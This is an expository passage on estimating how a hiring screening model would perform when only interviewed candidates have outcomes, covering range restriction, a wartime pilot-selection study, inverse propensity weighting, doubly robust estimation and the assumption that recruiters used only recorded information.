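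Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, traced some of the overcorrection to the use of national norms in place of recent data on local applicants. Fine (2025) compared how well the same assessment predicted the outcome in existing and applicant groups at two large financial institutions and found no significant difference. The applicant scores had no range restriction, but the people in the study were consumers, so it is only indirect evidence about hiring.

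Much of this dispute is about the value of U, which a firm testing a screening model can measure directly because it has application data for everyone and can score the whole pool. Sackett and colleagues say in their reply that they favour correction when this information is available. But the firm cannot learn from U what else its recruiters selected on, so a correction based on U alone can still fail, as it did in the invented example.

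### The pilots admitted regardless of their scores

The US Army Air Forces once collected outcomes for men it would normally have rejected. By 1943 it was choosing trainee pilots with a qualifying examination and a set of aptitude tests, which it combined into a pilot score from 1 to 9. Its psychologists proposed admitting about a thousand men regardless of their results. Some officers objected that the tests seemed to be working and that a study might expose serious defects in them. The psychologists argued that they could not improve the tests without the study, and the Army Air Forces approved it that June.

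It sent 1,143 physically qualified volunteers into pilot training. Their orders did not identify them to the schools as part of an experiment, and their service records omitted their pilot scores, so instructors had little chance to treat them differently.

Only 265 of the men, or 23%, graduated. Of the 442 with pilot scores of 1 to 3, 16 graduated, compared with 113 of the 199 with scores of 7 to 9. The examination and the tests had been identifying men who were likely to fail.

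The psychologists then asked what they would have seen if they had admitted men in the usual way. Of the 1,036 men in this analysis, only 136 would have met the standards in force at the end of the war. The correlations with success in training were:

| Test | All 1,036 men | The 136 who met the later standards |
|---|---|---|
| Combined pilot score | .64 | .18 |
| Instrument comprehension | .45 | .27 |
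| Mechanical principles | .44 | .03 |
| Complex coordination | .40 | −.03 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | .27 | .18 |

Evaluating the 136 alone would have made a strong selection system look weak and led the psychologists to discard good tests. The instrument comprehension and mechanical principles tests were almost equally informative in the full group, but the mechanical principles test appeared worthless among the 136.

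The standard correction would have recovered only part of the loss. If the 136 were the top 13% on a normally distributed pilot score, U would be about 2.3 and the formula would raise .18 to about .39, well short of .64. Some of the shortfall may be due to chance, since a correlation from 136 men is imprecise. The men also had to pass the qualifying examination, so they were not selected purely on the pilot score. An analyst with only those 136 records could not have told how far off the corrected figure was.

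## Reweighting interviewed candidates to represent the model's choices

Range restriction formulas adjust only the correlation between score and outcome. Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) instead gives an interviewed candidate more weight if recruiters rarely interviewed people with similar applications, much as a pollster who reached too few young people gives each young respondent extra weight.

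In the invented example, recruiters interviewed 160 people of type A and 60 of type B, while the model would pick 40 of type A and 180 of type B. If the analyst gives each interviewed type A candidate a weight of 1/4 and each type B candidate a weight of 3, the weighted group has the same mix as the model's picks.

### Deriving the weights

Let M equal 1 if the model would pick an applicant and 0 if it would not. The firm wants to know E[Y | M = 1], the average outcome among the model's picks. The formula Li and colleagues use for this average follows from three steps.

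The first step splits the model's yield by recorded information:

E[Y | M = 1] = Σ p(x | M = 1) × E[Y | M = 1, X = x],

where the sum runs over every kind of applicant x. In the example, this is type A's share of the picks times its pass rate, plus the same for type B. The step needs no assumption. The firm can calculate the shares, but it doesn't know the pass rates of the model's picks.

The second step substitutes the pass rate of interviewed candidates of the same kind:

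E[Y | M = 1, X = x] = E[Y | I = 1, X = x].

Reweighting relies on two assumptions. The first is that recruiters did not select on unobservables, so the people they interviewed are typical of applicants with the same recorded information, X. The second is that the model's choices also depend only on X. This is true if X contains everything the model uses, but it can fail if the model uses whole résumés and the analyst's data contain only degrees and job titles.

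The third step uses Bayes' rule to express the mix of the model's picks in terms of the mix of the interviewed group:

p(x | M = 1) = p(x | I = 1) × [P(M = 1 | x) / P(I = 1 | x)] × [P(I = 1) / P(M = 1)].

Reweighting requires overlap. If recruiters never interviewed a kind of applicant that the model would pick, the interview probability P(I = 1 | x) is zero for those applicants, and there is nobody to give the extra weight to.

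Combining the steps gives

E[Y | M = 1] = [P(I = 1) / P(M = 1)] × E[w(X) × Y | I = 1],

where w(X) = P(M = 1 | X) / P(I = 1 | X).

The fraction in front equals 1 when the model and the recruiters select the same number of people. The analyst then multiplies each interviewed candidate's outcome by the weight w and averages the results. The weight is the model's probability of picking such a person divided by the recruiters' probability.

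| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability of picking | 0.10 | 0.30 | |
| Recruiters' probability of interviewing | 0.40 | 0.10 | |
| Weight | 0.25 | 3 | |
| Interviewed | 160 | 60 | 220 |
| Interviewed, after weighting | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Passed | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| Passed, after weighting | 10 | 72 | 82 |

The estimated yield is (40 × 0.25 + 24 × 3) / 220 = 82/220 = 37.3%, compared with 29.1% for the recruiters. It is higher than the 32.9% among candidates whom both would choose because the weights return type B's share of the group to 82%. If the recruiters had used private information to reject 500 applicants with no chance of success, as in the earlier scenario, the calculation would still give 37.3%, although the model's real yield would be 11.6%.

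The definition of Y also assumes that each applicant has one outcome regardless of who else gets an interview. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) list this among the conditions for using IPW to evaluate an algorithm that assigns refugees to places in the United States, in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*. The assumption can easily fail in hiring. In the example, the model's picks would lead to 82 offers, while the recruiters' picks led to 64, and a firm with only 64 vacancies would have to turn some of the model's picks down. The 37.3% is best understood as the share of the model's picks who would meet the firm's current standard.

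The same method can represent other groups if the analyst changes the numerator of the weight. Bakhos and colleagues wanted to know about all applicants, so they replaced the model's probability with the overall hiring rate. To represent the people without an interview, the analyst divides the probability of not getting an interview by the probability of getting one. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026) use such weights in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* to evaluate classifiers on people who have no recorded outcome. In the example, the weights are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for type A and 0.9/0.1 = 9 for type B, which gives an estimated pass rate of 276/780, or 35.4%, for the applicants the recruiters turned down.

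### Estimating the interview propensity

The example has two types of applicant, and the analyst can read each type's interview rate from a table. Real applications differ in so many ways that almost every one is unique, so the analyst instead fits a statistical model that predicts the interview decision from recorded information. The analyst can fit this model to data on all applicants, because the firm knows who got an interview.

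The propensity model's probabilities have to be calibrated, meaning that recruiters should have interviewed about 10% of the applicants to whom it gives a 10% chance of an interview. Bakhos and colleagues recommend training the model on a measure of how accurate its probabilities are, such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual result (1 if the applicant was interviewed, 0 if not).

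When an event is rare, analysts often train on equal numbers of cases with and without it, which leaves the model's probabilities poorly calibrated. At a firm that interviews 5.7% of applicants, a model trained this way would give a typical applicant an interview probability of around 50%. The analyst can correct this by multiplying the predicted odds by 0.057/0.943, which turns a prediction of 50% back into 5.7%.

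IPW relies on recruiters sometimes making different decisions about similar applicants, and on those differences being unrelated to how the applicants would perform. A high AUC is therefore not the goal when modeling recruiters' decisions. If recorded information predicted those decisions perfectly, every applicant would have a propensity of 0 or 1, and no interviewed candidates could represent the people recruiters rejected.

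Next, the analyst checks overlap by looking at the propensities of the model's picks. In the example these are 40% and 10%, both comfortably above zero. If some picks had propensities close to zero, a firm could report a yield for only the others, or test a restricted model that doesn't pick such people. Bansak and colleagues did something similar by combining places that had received less than 1% of refugees into one group. Their revised algorithm assigned people to this group and then distributed them at random within it. A restricted screening model is easier to evaluate, but the firm loses the chance to find good candidates of a kind that recruiters overlook.

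The firm can also check the weights by comparing the weighted interviewed group with the model's picks. The two groups should be similar in everything the firm has recorded about both, including the share with a master's degree and the average years of experience. Any large difference means that the propensity model is poor or that the groups don't overlap enough.

As in the simpler test on interviewed candidates, the analyst should apply the weights only to people whose outcomes were not used to train the screening model. The analyst should also estimate each person's propensity with a model that was not trained on that person, because a model that had memorized recruiters' decisions would give interviewed candidates propensities that are too high.

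### Normalising the weights

Errors in the propensities can make the total weight too large or too small. Suppose the analyst estimates that recruiters interviewed 8% of type B applicants when the true figure is 10%. The weight for type B rises from 3 to 3.75, and the weighted passes rise to 100. Dividing by 220 gives a yield of 45.5%, but a small error in one propensity shouldn't affect the yield that much.

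The usual remedy is to divide by the total weight instead of the number of people:

estimated yield = Σ wY / Σ w.

The total weight is now 40 + 225 = 265, so the estimate is 100/265 = 37.7%, close to the correct 37.3%. Statisticians call this the normalised or Hájek estimator, and machine learning researchers call it SNIPS (self-normalised inverse propensity scoring). Unlike the plain version, it can't give a yield above 100%. For ranking and recommendation systems, *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) favours adding a correction term over dividing by the total weight.

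### Effective sample size

The weighted estimate depends mostly on the 60 type B candidates, so it is less precise than an ordinary average of 220 outcomes. The effective sample size measures the loss:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

In the example this is 220² / (160 × 0.25² + 60 × 3²) = 48,400/550 = 88. The estimate is about as precise as a simple average over 88 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 27% to 47%.

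The recruiters' 29.1% lies inside that interval, but the two yields come from the same 220 people, so their errors are related and the analyst should calculate a margin of error for the difference itself. The model's yield is 8.2 points higher, with a margin of 7.7, so the interval for the difference runs from 0.5 to 15.9 points. These margins treat the propensities as known. When the propensities are estimates, the analyst can resample the applicants with replacement many times and repeat the whole procedure on each sample to see how much the result varies.

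All 220 candidates contribute in the example because the model picks at random within each type. Most screening models produce a fixed ranking, so an applicant's probability of selection is either 1 or 0, and interviewed candidates whom the model would reject get no weight. If the proposed model had already selected its 220 applicants, the estimate would depend on the 34 or so whom recruiters had also interviewed. Each of the 16 type A candidates would have a weight of 2.5, and each of the 18 type B candidates a weight of 10. The effective sample size would be about 25, and the margin of error would grow from 10 points to 19.

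A large effective sample does not mean that the estimate is unbiased. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) shows this in tests of whether language models' written reasoning is faithful. Some of these tests use only the problems a model solved correctly. Results for the full set were also available in this case, so the paper could check whether weighting recovered them. The weights looked acceptable, with a maximum of 3.83 and an effective sample of 472, but they removed only 23% of the gap between results on the selected problems and on the full set. Weights from a more flexible propensity model removed 34%.

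### Capping extreme weights

Analysts often cap the largest weights so that a few people can't dominate the result. The cap makes the estimate more stable but introduces bias. In the example, a cap of 2 would reduce type B's weight from 3 to 2. The normalised estimate would become (10 + 48) / (40 + 120) = 36.3%, which is the yield of a group that is 75% type B instead of 82%. The effective sample size would rise from 88 to 102, and the margin of error would shrink by less than a point.

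The bias is small here because the analyst normalised the weights after capping them. Dividing the same 58 weighted passes by 220 gives 26.4%, which would wrongly make the model look worse than the recruiters. Even with normalisation, a cap pulls the estimate towards the kinds of people recruiters already favoured, for whom the model's choices differ least from the recruiters'.

Bakhos and colleagues set the cap at the average weight multiplied by the square root of the number of people with outcomes. For 220 interviewed candidates with an average weight of 1, the cap is 14.8, which would not change any weights in the example. A firm can also report its estimate under several caps. If the estimate changes a lot, it depends on the people with the largest weights, and the firm should look at who they are.

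### Amazon's simulation

Bakhos and colleagues tested these versions of IPW in a 2024 simulation. They estimated the correlation between an assessment score and job performance among all candidates, using performance data only from those hired. Because they generated the data, they knew the true correlation.

The simulations covered three patterns of relationship between score and performance. In the first, "linear", the two follow the straight-line relationship that traditional range restriction corrections assume. The second, "overfit", has a strong group and a weak group of candidates. The score predicts performance in the strong group but is useless in the weak one, which makes up 70% of candidates but few of those hired. In one sample, the correlation was .78 among people hired and .49 among all candidates. A screening model trained on past hires could easily show this pattern. The third,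 "well-fit", has two groups of equal size, and the score correlates more strongly with performance in the full pool (.71) than among those hired (.64).

The researchers generated 1,000 data sets of each pattern at each of three sizes. The table gives the average error in the estimated correlation for data sets of 100,000 candidates.

| Method | Linear | Overfit | Well-fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −.020 | .122 | −.151 |
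| Traditional, for selection on performance | .004 | .216 | .083 |
| Traditional, for selection on the score | −.016 | .143 | −.081 |
| Traditional, for selection on an unmeasured variable | .003 | .146 | .000 |
| Plain IPW | −.101 | −.128 | −.157 |
| Capped IPW | −.101 | −.075 | −.098 |
| Normalised IPW | −.004 | −.022 | .000 |
| Capped and normalised IPW | −.004 | −.008 | .000 |

The traditional corrections made the overfit pattern worse than it was with no correction, and more data didn't help. The correction for selection on an unmeasured variable did well on the other two patterns, but it requires the spread of job performance among all applicants, which a real firm doesn't know.

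Plain IPW also did badly, tending to underestimate high correlations. Bakhos and colleagues attributed this to errors in the propensities, which they had created by adding random noise to each candidate's true log-odds of being hired. Such noise inflates the weights on average, because underestimating a propensity raises a weight more than an equal overestimate lowers it. With the amount of noise they used, the weights of unlikely hires would be up to 65% too large on average, and plain IPW would overstate their success in a yield calculation by the same proportion. Normalising removes most of this error, and capping also reduces the variation between data sets.

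The simulation is good evidence for normalising, but it gave IPW an advantage that a firm would lack. The estimated propensities were the true ones plus noise, so they reflected everything that influenced hiring. In the linear pattern, the chance of being hired even depended on the candidate's later performance. A firm has to estimate propensities from recorded information, and the simulation doesn't show how well IPW works when recruiters know more than was recorded.

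### Adding a prediction of the outcome

A firm could avoid weights by training a second model to predict who would pass and averaging its predictions over the screening model's picks. But both models could learn from the same lucky results. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated refugee placements in which no assignment policy could affect employment. Every evaluation based on predictions alone showed an improvement, even when the prediction models were accurate and calibrated. IPW estimates were unbiased but imprecise.

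Doubly robust estimation combines the two approaches. Let f(x) be the predicted pass rate for an applicant of kind x, and let n be the number of people the model would pick. The estimate is

(1/n) × [Σ f(x) over the model's picks + Σ w × (Y − f(x)) over interviewed candidates].

The first sum is the prediction, and the second corrects it using the weighted errors among interviewed candidates. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts pass rates of 30% for type A and 35% for type B. The predictions alone give (12 + 63)/220 = 34.1%. Among interviewed candidates, type A had eight fewer passes than predicted and type B had three more, so the correction is 0.25 × (−8) + 3 × 3 = 7. The estimate becomes (75 + 7)/220 = 37.3%, the same as before.

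The estimate is also correct if the weights are wrong but the outcome model is right. If the model correctly predicts 25% and 40%, the errors within each type sum to zero, and the estimate is 37.3% whatever the weights. The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. If both are wrong, the remaining bias depends on the product of their errors. For example, if the analyst uses the wrong predictions above and also gives type B a weight of 1.5 instead of 3, the estimate is 35.2%. The shortfall of two points is type B's prediction error of 5 points, times the missing half of its weight, times its 82% share of the picks.

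This property lets evaluators use flexible machine learning for both models and still calculate a valid margin of error. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses a related estimator to compare the accuracy and fairness of many possible algorithms at once. However, double robustness does not protect against selection on unobservables, because both the predictions and the weights rely on interviewed candidates being typical of people with the same recorded information.

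Bansak and colleagues show how much the choice of method can matter. They used records from a large US resettlement agency that had placed refugees nearly at random, so the assumption about unobservables is more believable than in hiring. The actual employment rate was 33.7%. In their first data set, the estimated gains from using the algorithm, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were as follows.

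| Method | Small places kept separate | Small places combined |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised IPW | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 17.7 (4.2 to 31.1) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 14.6 (1.4 to 27.7) |
| Predictions alone | 13.2 | 12.5 |

Every method estimates a gain, and Bansak and colleagues conclude that their earlier results, which relied on predictions alone, did not come from the winner's curse. But the intervals are wide enough that those results could still be somewhat exaggerated. In their second data set, normalised IPW estimated a gain of 4.3 points with a margin of about 11 points, and the doubly robust method estimated 8.5 points with a margin of about 8.5. A firm that calculated only one of these estimates could be much too confident about the size of the improvement.

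### Weighting to train a model

Inverse propensity weights can change the result of an evaluation a great deal because they change the mix of people in an average. Analysts also use similar weights to train screening models, where they often change very little. A flexible model trained on the interviewed candidates in the example would learn pass rates of 25% for type A and 40% for type B, and counting every type B candidate three times would not change the 40%.

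Weights affect training mainly when the model is too simple to fit every kind of applicant well. For example, a model that fits a single straight line across all levels of experience will be more accurate at some levels than others, and the weights determine which ones.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper about predicting heart problems from electrocardiograms, evaluated weighted training in a simulation where doctors had tested only some patients. Training on the tested patients produced a model that ranked people in the wrong order. Weights based on the recorded information made no difference. Weights that also used a hidden factor raised the AUC to 0.638, but a real analyst's data would not include that factor.

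Li and colleagues did not correct their training data for selection, and they knew of no commercial screening tool that did. A model trained without weights can still be good. The firm can check this by using weights in the evaluation, whether or not it used them in training.

### The results at a Fortune 500 company

Li and colleagues used IPW to estimate how their models would have performed on all 39,947 later applicants, of whom recruiters had interviewed 2,275. The estimated hiring yield was 32% for the conventional supervised model and 27% for the exploring model, which favours applicants whose prospects are uncertain. The recruiters' yield was about 10%.

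The method did not give every model a high estimated yield. When the researchers required a supervised model to match the racial make-up of the applicant pool, its estimated yield was about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The exploring model's estimated yield was slightly lower when it had no information on race, ethnicity or gender, but still much higher than the recruiters'.

To check overlap, Li and colleagues plotted the estimated interview propensities of the models' picks. All were strictly between 0 and 1, with no concentration near zero. The strict bounds are uninformative because they estimated the propensities by logistic regression, which never predicts exactly 0 or 1. The lack of concentration near zero is more reassuring, but "near zero" is hard to judge at a company that interviews so few people. Calibrated propensities would average about 6% across the pool. On a chart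 that runs from 0 to 1, the difference between 6% and 1% is barely visible, but a propensity of 6% gives a weight of about 17, while 1% gives a weight of 100.

These weights matter because the models pick from a fixed ranking, so only people whom both the model and the recruiters chose can contribute to the estimate. If recruiters interviewed the model's picks no more often than other applicants, about 130 of the 2,275 picks would have outcomes, and each would stand for almost 18 people. A yield of 32% would then come from about 41 hires. One person with a propensity of 1% would stand for 100 picks, and whether the company hired that person would change the estimate by more than four points.

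Chance is still unlikely to explain the whole gap between 32% and 10%. With 130 equally weighted people, the margin of error would be about eight points. The interval around 32% would include 10% only if the effective sample fell to about 17 people. The difference between the two models is much less certain. Li and colleagues describe their estimates over time as somewhat noisy and found no statistically significant difference between the models' yields.

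The 32% estimate is also well above the hiring rate of about 18% among the quarter of interviewed candidates whom the supervised model ranked highest. It might reasonably be higher, because the model's picks from the full pool are a more select group and the weights favour people whom recruiters were less likely to choose, who did slightly better in this data. But the gap means that the estimate depends on a small and unusual part of the interviewed group. The weights could also be wrong if recruiters' preferences had changed by 2018, because the propensities came from a model of their decisions in 2016 and 2017.

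About 230 of the 2,275 interviews led to a hire. A 32% yield would have meant more than 700 hires, and the company may not have had that many vacancies. The more likely benefit is that it could have filled the same jobs with far fewer interviews.

### When the applicant pool changes too

The estimates so far describe how a model would have performed on a firm's past applicants. The firm will use the model on future applicants, who may be different. A new job advertisement or a recession can change who applies.

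Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, developed a method for evaluating a model when the population changes and outcomes are selectively missing. They multiply two weights. The first is the inverse of the probability that a person's outcome was observed, as in ordinary IPW. The second is how common that kind of person is in the new population relative to the old one.

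Suppose that next year the firm in the example attracts 200 type A and 800 type B applicants, and the model still picks 10% of type A and 30% of type B. It would pick 20 type A and 240 type B applicants. Type A is half as common as before and type B is a third more common, so the weights change from 0.25 and 3 to 0.125 and 4. The estimated yield is (40 × 0.125 + 24 × 4) / 260 = 38.8%. The effective sample size falls from 88 to 70 because more of the estimate depends on the same 60 type B people.

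The second weight requires two more assumptions. Applicants of a given kind must have the same chance of success in both pools, which would not hold if, say, the firm raised its hiring standards. Every kind of applicant in the new pool must also appear in the old one. Ulichney and Coston point out that an analyst can't test the first assumption from the data, and the same is true of the assumption of no selection on unobservables.

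They put the two weights into a doubly robust estimator and tested it on records from US intensive care units. They trained a model on patients at one hospital and estimated its average prediction error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. They simulated the outcomes so that they would know the true error, and made outcomes missing more often for older patients, who were also at higher risk. Their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be badly off, as could multiplying the weights without an outcome model. The estimator's advantage in overall error was less consistent. At two of the hospitals, a method that corrected for one problem did about as well, and at the third the results were too uncertain to rank the methods.

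Ulichney and Coston then used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. Nobody knows the true error here, but the estimates varied by method. For a blood test used to detect heart failure, correcting only for the missing results gave significantly lower error estimates at two of the hospitals than correcting for both problems. Multiplying the weights alone gave relatively wide intervals.

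A final set of simulations broke each assumption in turn. The doubly robust estimator stayed close to the truth when some kinds of people rarely had outcomes and when the two populations differed sharply. But when a hidden variable influenced both who had an outcome and what the outcome was, every method became more biased as that variable's influence grew.

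## When it is credible that recruiters used only recorded information

An analyst cannot tell from the weights whether something unrecorded influenced both the interview decision and the outcome. The credibility of a reweighted estimate depends on what recruiters knew when they chose whom to interview, and on whether that knowledge helped them pick people who would pass.

### What the assumption requires

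The assumption of no selection on unobservables, E[Y | X, I = 1] = E[Y | X, I = 0], can hold even if recruiters use facts that are missing from the data, as long as those facts don't predict the outcome among applicants with the same recorded information. Suppose a recruiter approves more type B applicants on quiet mornings than on busy afternoons. The time of day affects who gets an interview, but type B applicants reviewed in the morning are no better than those reviewed in the afternoon, so the ones who get interviews are still typical of type B.

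The assumption can hold even if recruiters are incompetent or unfair. They could reject most type B applicants out of prejudice without violating it, as long as they chose the few they interviewed more or less at random. It also concerns only averages, so it could still hold if two hidden influences had opposite effects that cancelled out.

Whether a fact predicts the outcome depends on how the firm defines the outcome. Li and colleagues cite a study of elite professional services firms in which recruiters favoured applicants who shared their hobbies, such as squash. Playing squash probably has little to do with doing the job well, but if the interviewers also like squash players, those candidates will pass more often. The hobby is then an unobservable that predicts the outcome when the outcome is passing the interview.

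The hidden fact may be about the vacancy rather than the applicant. A recruiter with an urgent vacancy may interview more people, and the interviewers may be more willing to pass them. Li and colleagues included characteristics of the job search in their models to account for such differences in demand.

### The cost of being wrong

In the invented example, reweighting gave the model a yield of 37.3% by assuming that the 540 type B applicants without an interview would pass at 40%, like the 60 with one. Suppose instead that the recruiters had spotted the strong applicants and the 540 would pass at only 10%. The model's 220 picks would then produce:

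- 10 passes from 40 type A applicants, at 25%
- 7.2 passes from the 18 type B applicants whom the recruiters also interviewed, at 40%
- 16.2 passes from the other 162 type B applicants, at 10%.

That gives 33.4 passes out of 220, a true yield of 15.2%. The recruiters' yield was 29.1%, so a firm that trusted the estimate would replace its recruiters with a model that has about half their yield.

Rambachan and colleagues describe hidden selection by the gap in average outcome between selected and unselected people with the same recorded information. That gap leads directly to the size of the error. Because the model in the example picks at random within each type, each type adds

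(share of the model's picks) × (share of that type without an interview) × (gap in pass rates).

For type B this is 0.82 × 0.90 × 0.30, or 22 percentage points. If the recruiters had also chosen the stronger type A applicants, and the other 240 would pass at a rate of 10% instead of 25%, type A would add only 0.18 × 0.60 × 0.15, or 1.6 percentage points. Hidden selection causes the most error for the kinds of applicant that the model favours and the recruiters rarely interviewed.

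The direction of the error depends on how recruiters used what the data left out.

| Recruiters' use of unrecorded facts | Pass rate of the 540 | Model's true yield | Error in the 37.3% estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled: they chose stronger applicants | 10% | 15.2% | 22.1 points too high |
| Noisy: their choices were unrelated to the outcome | 40% | 37.3% | None |
| Perverse: they chose weaker applicants | 50% | 44.6% | 7.4 points too low |

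When recruiters are skilled at using unrecorded facts, reweighting makes the model look better than it is, because the outcomes of the candidates they chose partly reflect what only the recruiters knew. Firms whose recruiters are best at this are therefore the most likely to replace them by mistake. Skill in judging recorded information causes no bias, because the weights account for it.

Perverse selection could easily happen. For example, recruiters might favour polished résumés when the weaker applicants are the ones who paid someone to polish them. Li and colleagues raise the possibility that the recruiters they studied were actively bad at choosing candidates, in which case the paper's estimates for the models could be too low.

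There is some evidence that recruiters' decisions are noisy. Lerner and Bergman, in *Are recruiters better than a coin flip at judging resumes?*, report an experiment in which 76 technical recruiters each judged about 30 engineers' résumés. The engineers had all done practice interviews on interviewing.io, which published the results, so the researchers knew how each had performed.

The recruiters' decisions matched the engineers' results 55% of the time. Two recruiters who read the same résumé agreed on whether to interview the person 64% of the time. Recruiters said yes to 62% of candidates, so two people saying yes at random at that rate would have agreed 53% of the time.

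The recruiters predicted slightly better than chance. Of the engineers they gave a 95–100% chance of passing, 64% passed, compared with 47% of those they gave a 0–5% chance. But this small advantage may have come from facts that a firm would record, such as a well-known employer. Disagreement between recruiters doesn't prove that they used only recorded information, since two recruiters will also disagree when one notices something useful that the other misses.

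Cowgill (2020) tests this more directly in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, using data from a company hiring software engineers. When Cowgill predicted interview results from both the human screeners' and an algorithm's assessments, the algorithm's received nearly all the weight. If the screeners had known something useful that was missing from the algorithm's data, their assessments should have improved the prediction. This supports the assumption that screeners at that company used only recorded information, but screeners elsewhere may also use information that isn't recorded.

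### The argument for the assumption at one company

Li and colleagues argue that the recruiters in their study had very little information beyond what the researchers had. The recruiters never met applicants, and their software reduced each application to a fixed set of fields, so they generally didn't see cover letters or even the formatting of a résumé.

To make the assumption more credible, the researchers removed all applications from campus recruiting, where applicants could meet company staff at visits and information sessions. They also removed duplicates and applications for temporary jobs or cancelled postings, which left about a third of the original 258,527. Because the sample excludes campus recruiting, the results don't show how a model would do there.

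Even with fixed fields, the recruiters could see details that the researchers simplified when they turned each application into 106 variables.

| Information | What the researchers' data contain |
|---|---|
| University | Its region and whether it belongs to a group such as the US top 25 or top 50 |
| Major | One of 43 standard majors, with software engineering counted as computer science |
| Work history | Indicators such as experience at a Fortune 500 company, in finance or in a quantitative job |

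Recruiters are most likely to notice the names of universities and employers. Recruiters in Lerner and Bergman's experiment spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé and were 35% more likely to choose someone who had worked at a top technology company.

Knowledge of programming languages may matter more. The company often preferred candidates who knew Python, R or SQL, but none of the variables that Li and colleagues describe records which languages a candidate knew. If recruiters could see this information, they could use it, and it might well predict success in a data science interview. The indicator for quantitative jobs would capture only part of it.

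Li and colleagues report that adding more detail to their existing variables did not improve their model's AUC. This is only mildly reassuring, because they trained the hiring model on fewer than 500 people, too few to reveal differences between individual universities. About 9% of the 2,617 interviewed candidates in the training data were hired, and they trained the model on equal numbers of hires and others.

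Recorded information also leaves many of the recruiters' decisions unexplained. The researchers' model of those decisions correctly classified 73% of applicants who weren't interviewed and 68% of those who were. The errors could reflect chance, differences between recruiters or useful details missing from the data, and it isn't possible to distinguish these explanations from the accuracy figures alone.

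The assumption is still more credible here than in most hiring, because the recruiters did not talk to applicants and the missing details are fairly limited. Li and colleagues still worried that it might not hold, and tested it using the company's random assignment of applicants to recruiters.

### Where the assumption is weaker

Many recruiters know much more about applicants than the ones in that study did.

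Referrals are only a small problem for this assumption if the firm records them. About 13% of the applicants in Li and colleagues' data were referred. But a yes-or-no field doesn't show who referred the applicant or how warmly. An employee who has worked with the applicant may tell the recruiter things that a résumé wouldn't contain.

Cover letters can show how well an applicant writes and how much they want the job. Firms often keep these letters, so an analyst may be able to turn this information into recorded variables.

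**Web searches** are harder to reconstruct. A recruiter may look at an applicant's code or professional profile online, but the firm's system won't record what the recruiter saw, and the page may have changed by the time an analyst looks.

Phone calls make it less credible that recruiters used only recorded information. A recruiter who talks to an applicant for ten minutes learns how well the person communicates, and interviewers often judge the same thing. A firm that screens by phone should record a score from every call or treat the call as a separate stage with its own missing outcomes.

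**A hiring manager's request** to interview a particular person may be the most serious problem, because the manager can influence both who is interviewed and who gets an offer. Suppose five of the 60 type B interviews in the example came from such requests and all five candidates passed. Of the other 55, 19 passed (34.5%). Leaving out the five reduces the model's estimated yield from 37.3% to 32.8%. A firm can easily make this correction if it logs these requests. Otherwise, it will treat the requested candidates as typical of type B.

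### Outcomes after an offer

When the outcome is whether someone would join the firm if interviewed, candidates' private reasons for refusing an offer don't necessarily cause bias, but they do if recruiters can guess them. If recruiters reject applicants who are likely to go elsewhere, the applicants they interview will accept offers more often than similar applicants who weren't interviewed would have.

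Job performance is harder to evaluate because interviewers also affect who gets hired. They base their decisions on what happens in the interview, so adjusting for application data can't make the people they pass comparable to those they fail. The analyst would need at least the interview scores.

Candidates who accept an offer may also differ from those who refuse. In Cowgill's experiment, candidates whom only the algorithm chose were 18% more likely to accept an offer and 12% less likely to show signs of competing offers when negotiating salaries. If the best candidates tend to have other offers, the performance of those who join will understate that of everyone to whom the firm made an offer.

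In the invented example, performance data would exist only for the 12 type B candidates who accepted offers, out of 600 applicants. Each would have to represent 50 people, and the analyst would have to believe that the 12 were still typical of the 600 after recruiters, interviewers and candidates had all made their decisions.

### Why more data can make the problem worse

Adding missing fields makes it more likely that the data include whatever influenced the decision. But it also makes the decision easier to predict, which leaves fewer similar people with different decisions to compare. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) explains this tradeoff.

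Suppose the firm in the example goes back to the résumés of its type B applicants and records who listed Python.

| Type B applicants | Listed Python | Did not list Python |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 400 |
| Interviewed | 50 | 10 |
| Passed | 22 (44%) | 2 (20%) |
| Model's picks | 60 | 120 |
| Weight | 1.2 | 12 |

The model ignores Python and still picks 30% of each group. The expected passes are 10 from type A, 26.4 from the type B applicants who listed Python and 24 from those who did not. The estimated yield is 60.4/220 = 27.5%, slightly below the recruiters' 29.1%.

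The new estimate is easier to believe because the recruiters clearly favoured people who listed Python, but it is less precise. The effective sample size falls from 88 to 32, and the margin of error grows from about 10 points to 14. Ten people now represent more than half of the model's picks, and one more pass among them would raise the estimated yield by 5.5 points.

If the recruiters had interviewed only people who listed Python, the firm would know exactly why the other 400 got no interview, but it would have no outcomes from people who didn't list Python to use in estimating theirs.

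Many small influences can have the same effect as one large one. If an applicant starts with a 10% chance of an interview and each of ten unrelated details halves the odds, the chance falls to about 0.01%. D'Amour and colleagues prove a related result. Suppose every applicant has at least some fixed minimum chance of being selected and of being rejected. Then the difference between the selected and rejected groups, averaged across all recorded variables, must shrink towards zero as the number of variables grows, unless the variables are strongly correlated.

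A firm evaluating its model needs only the half of that condition that rules out very low interview probabilities, since it already has outcomes for people who were certain to get an interview. But low probabilities are the main problem in hiring. Recruiters choose people because they differ from the rest, so an analyst with hundreds of variables that are unrelated to one another should expect to find kinds of applicant whom recruiters almost never interview.

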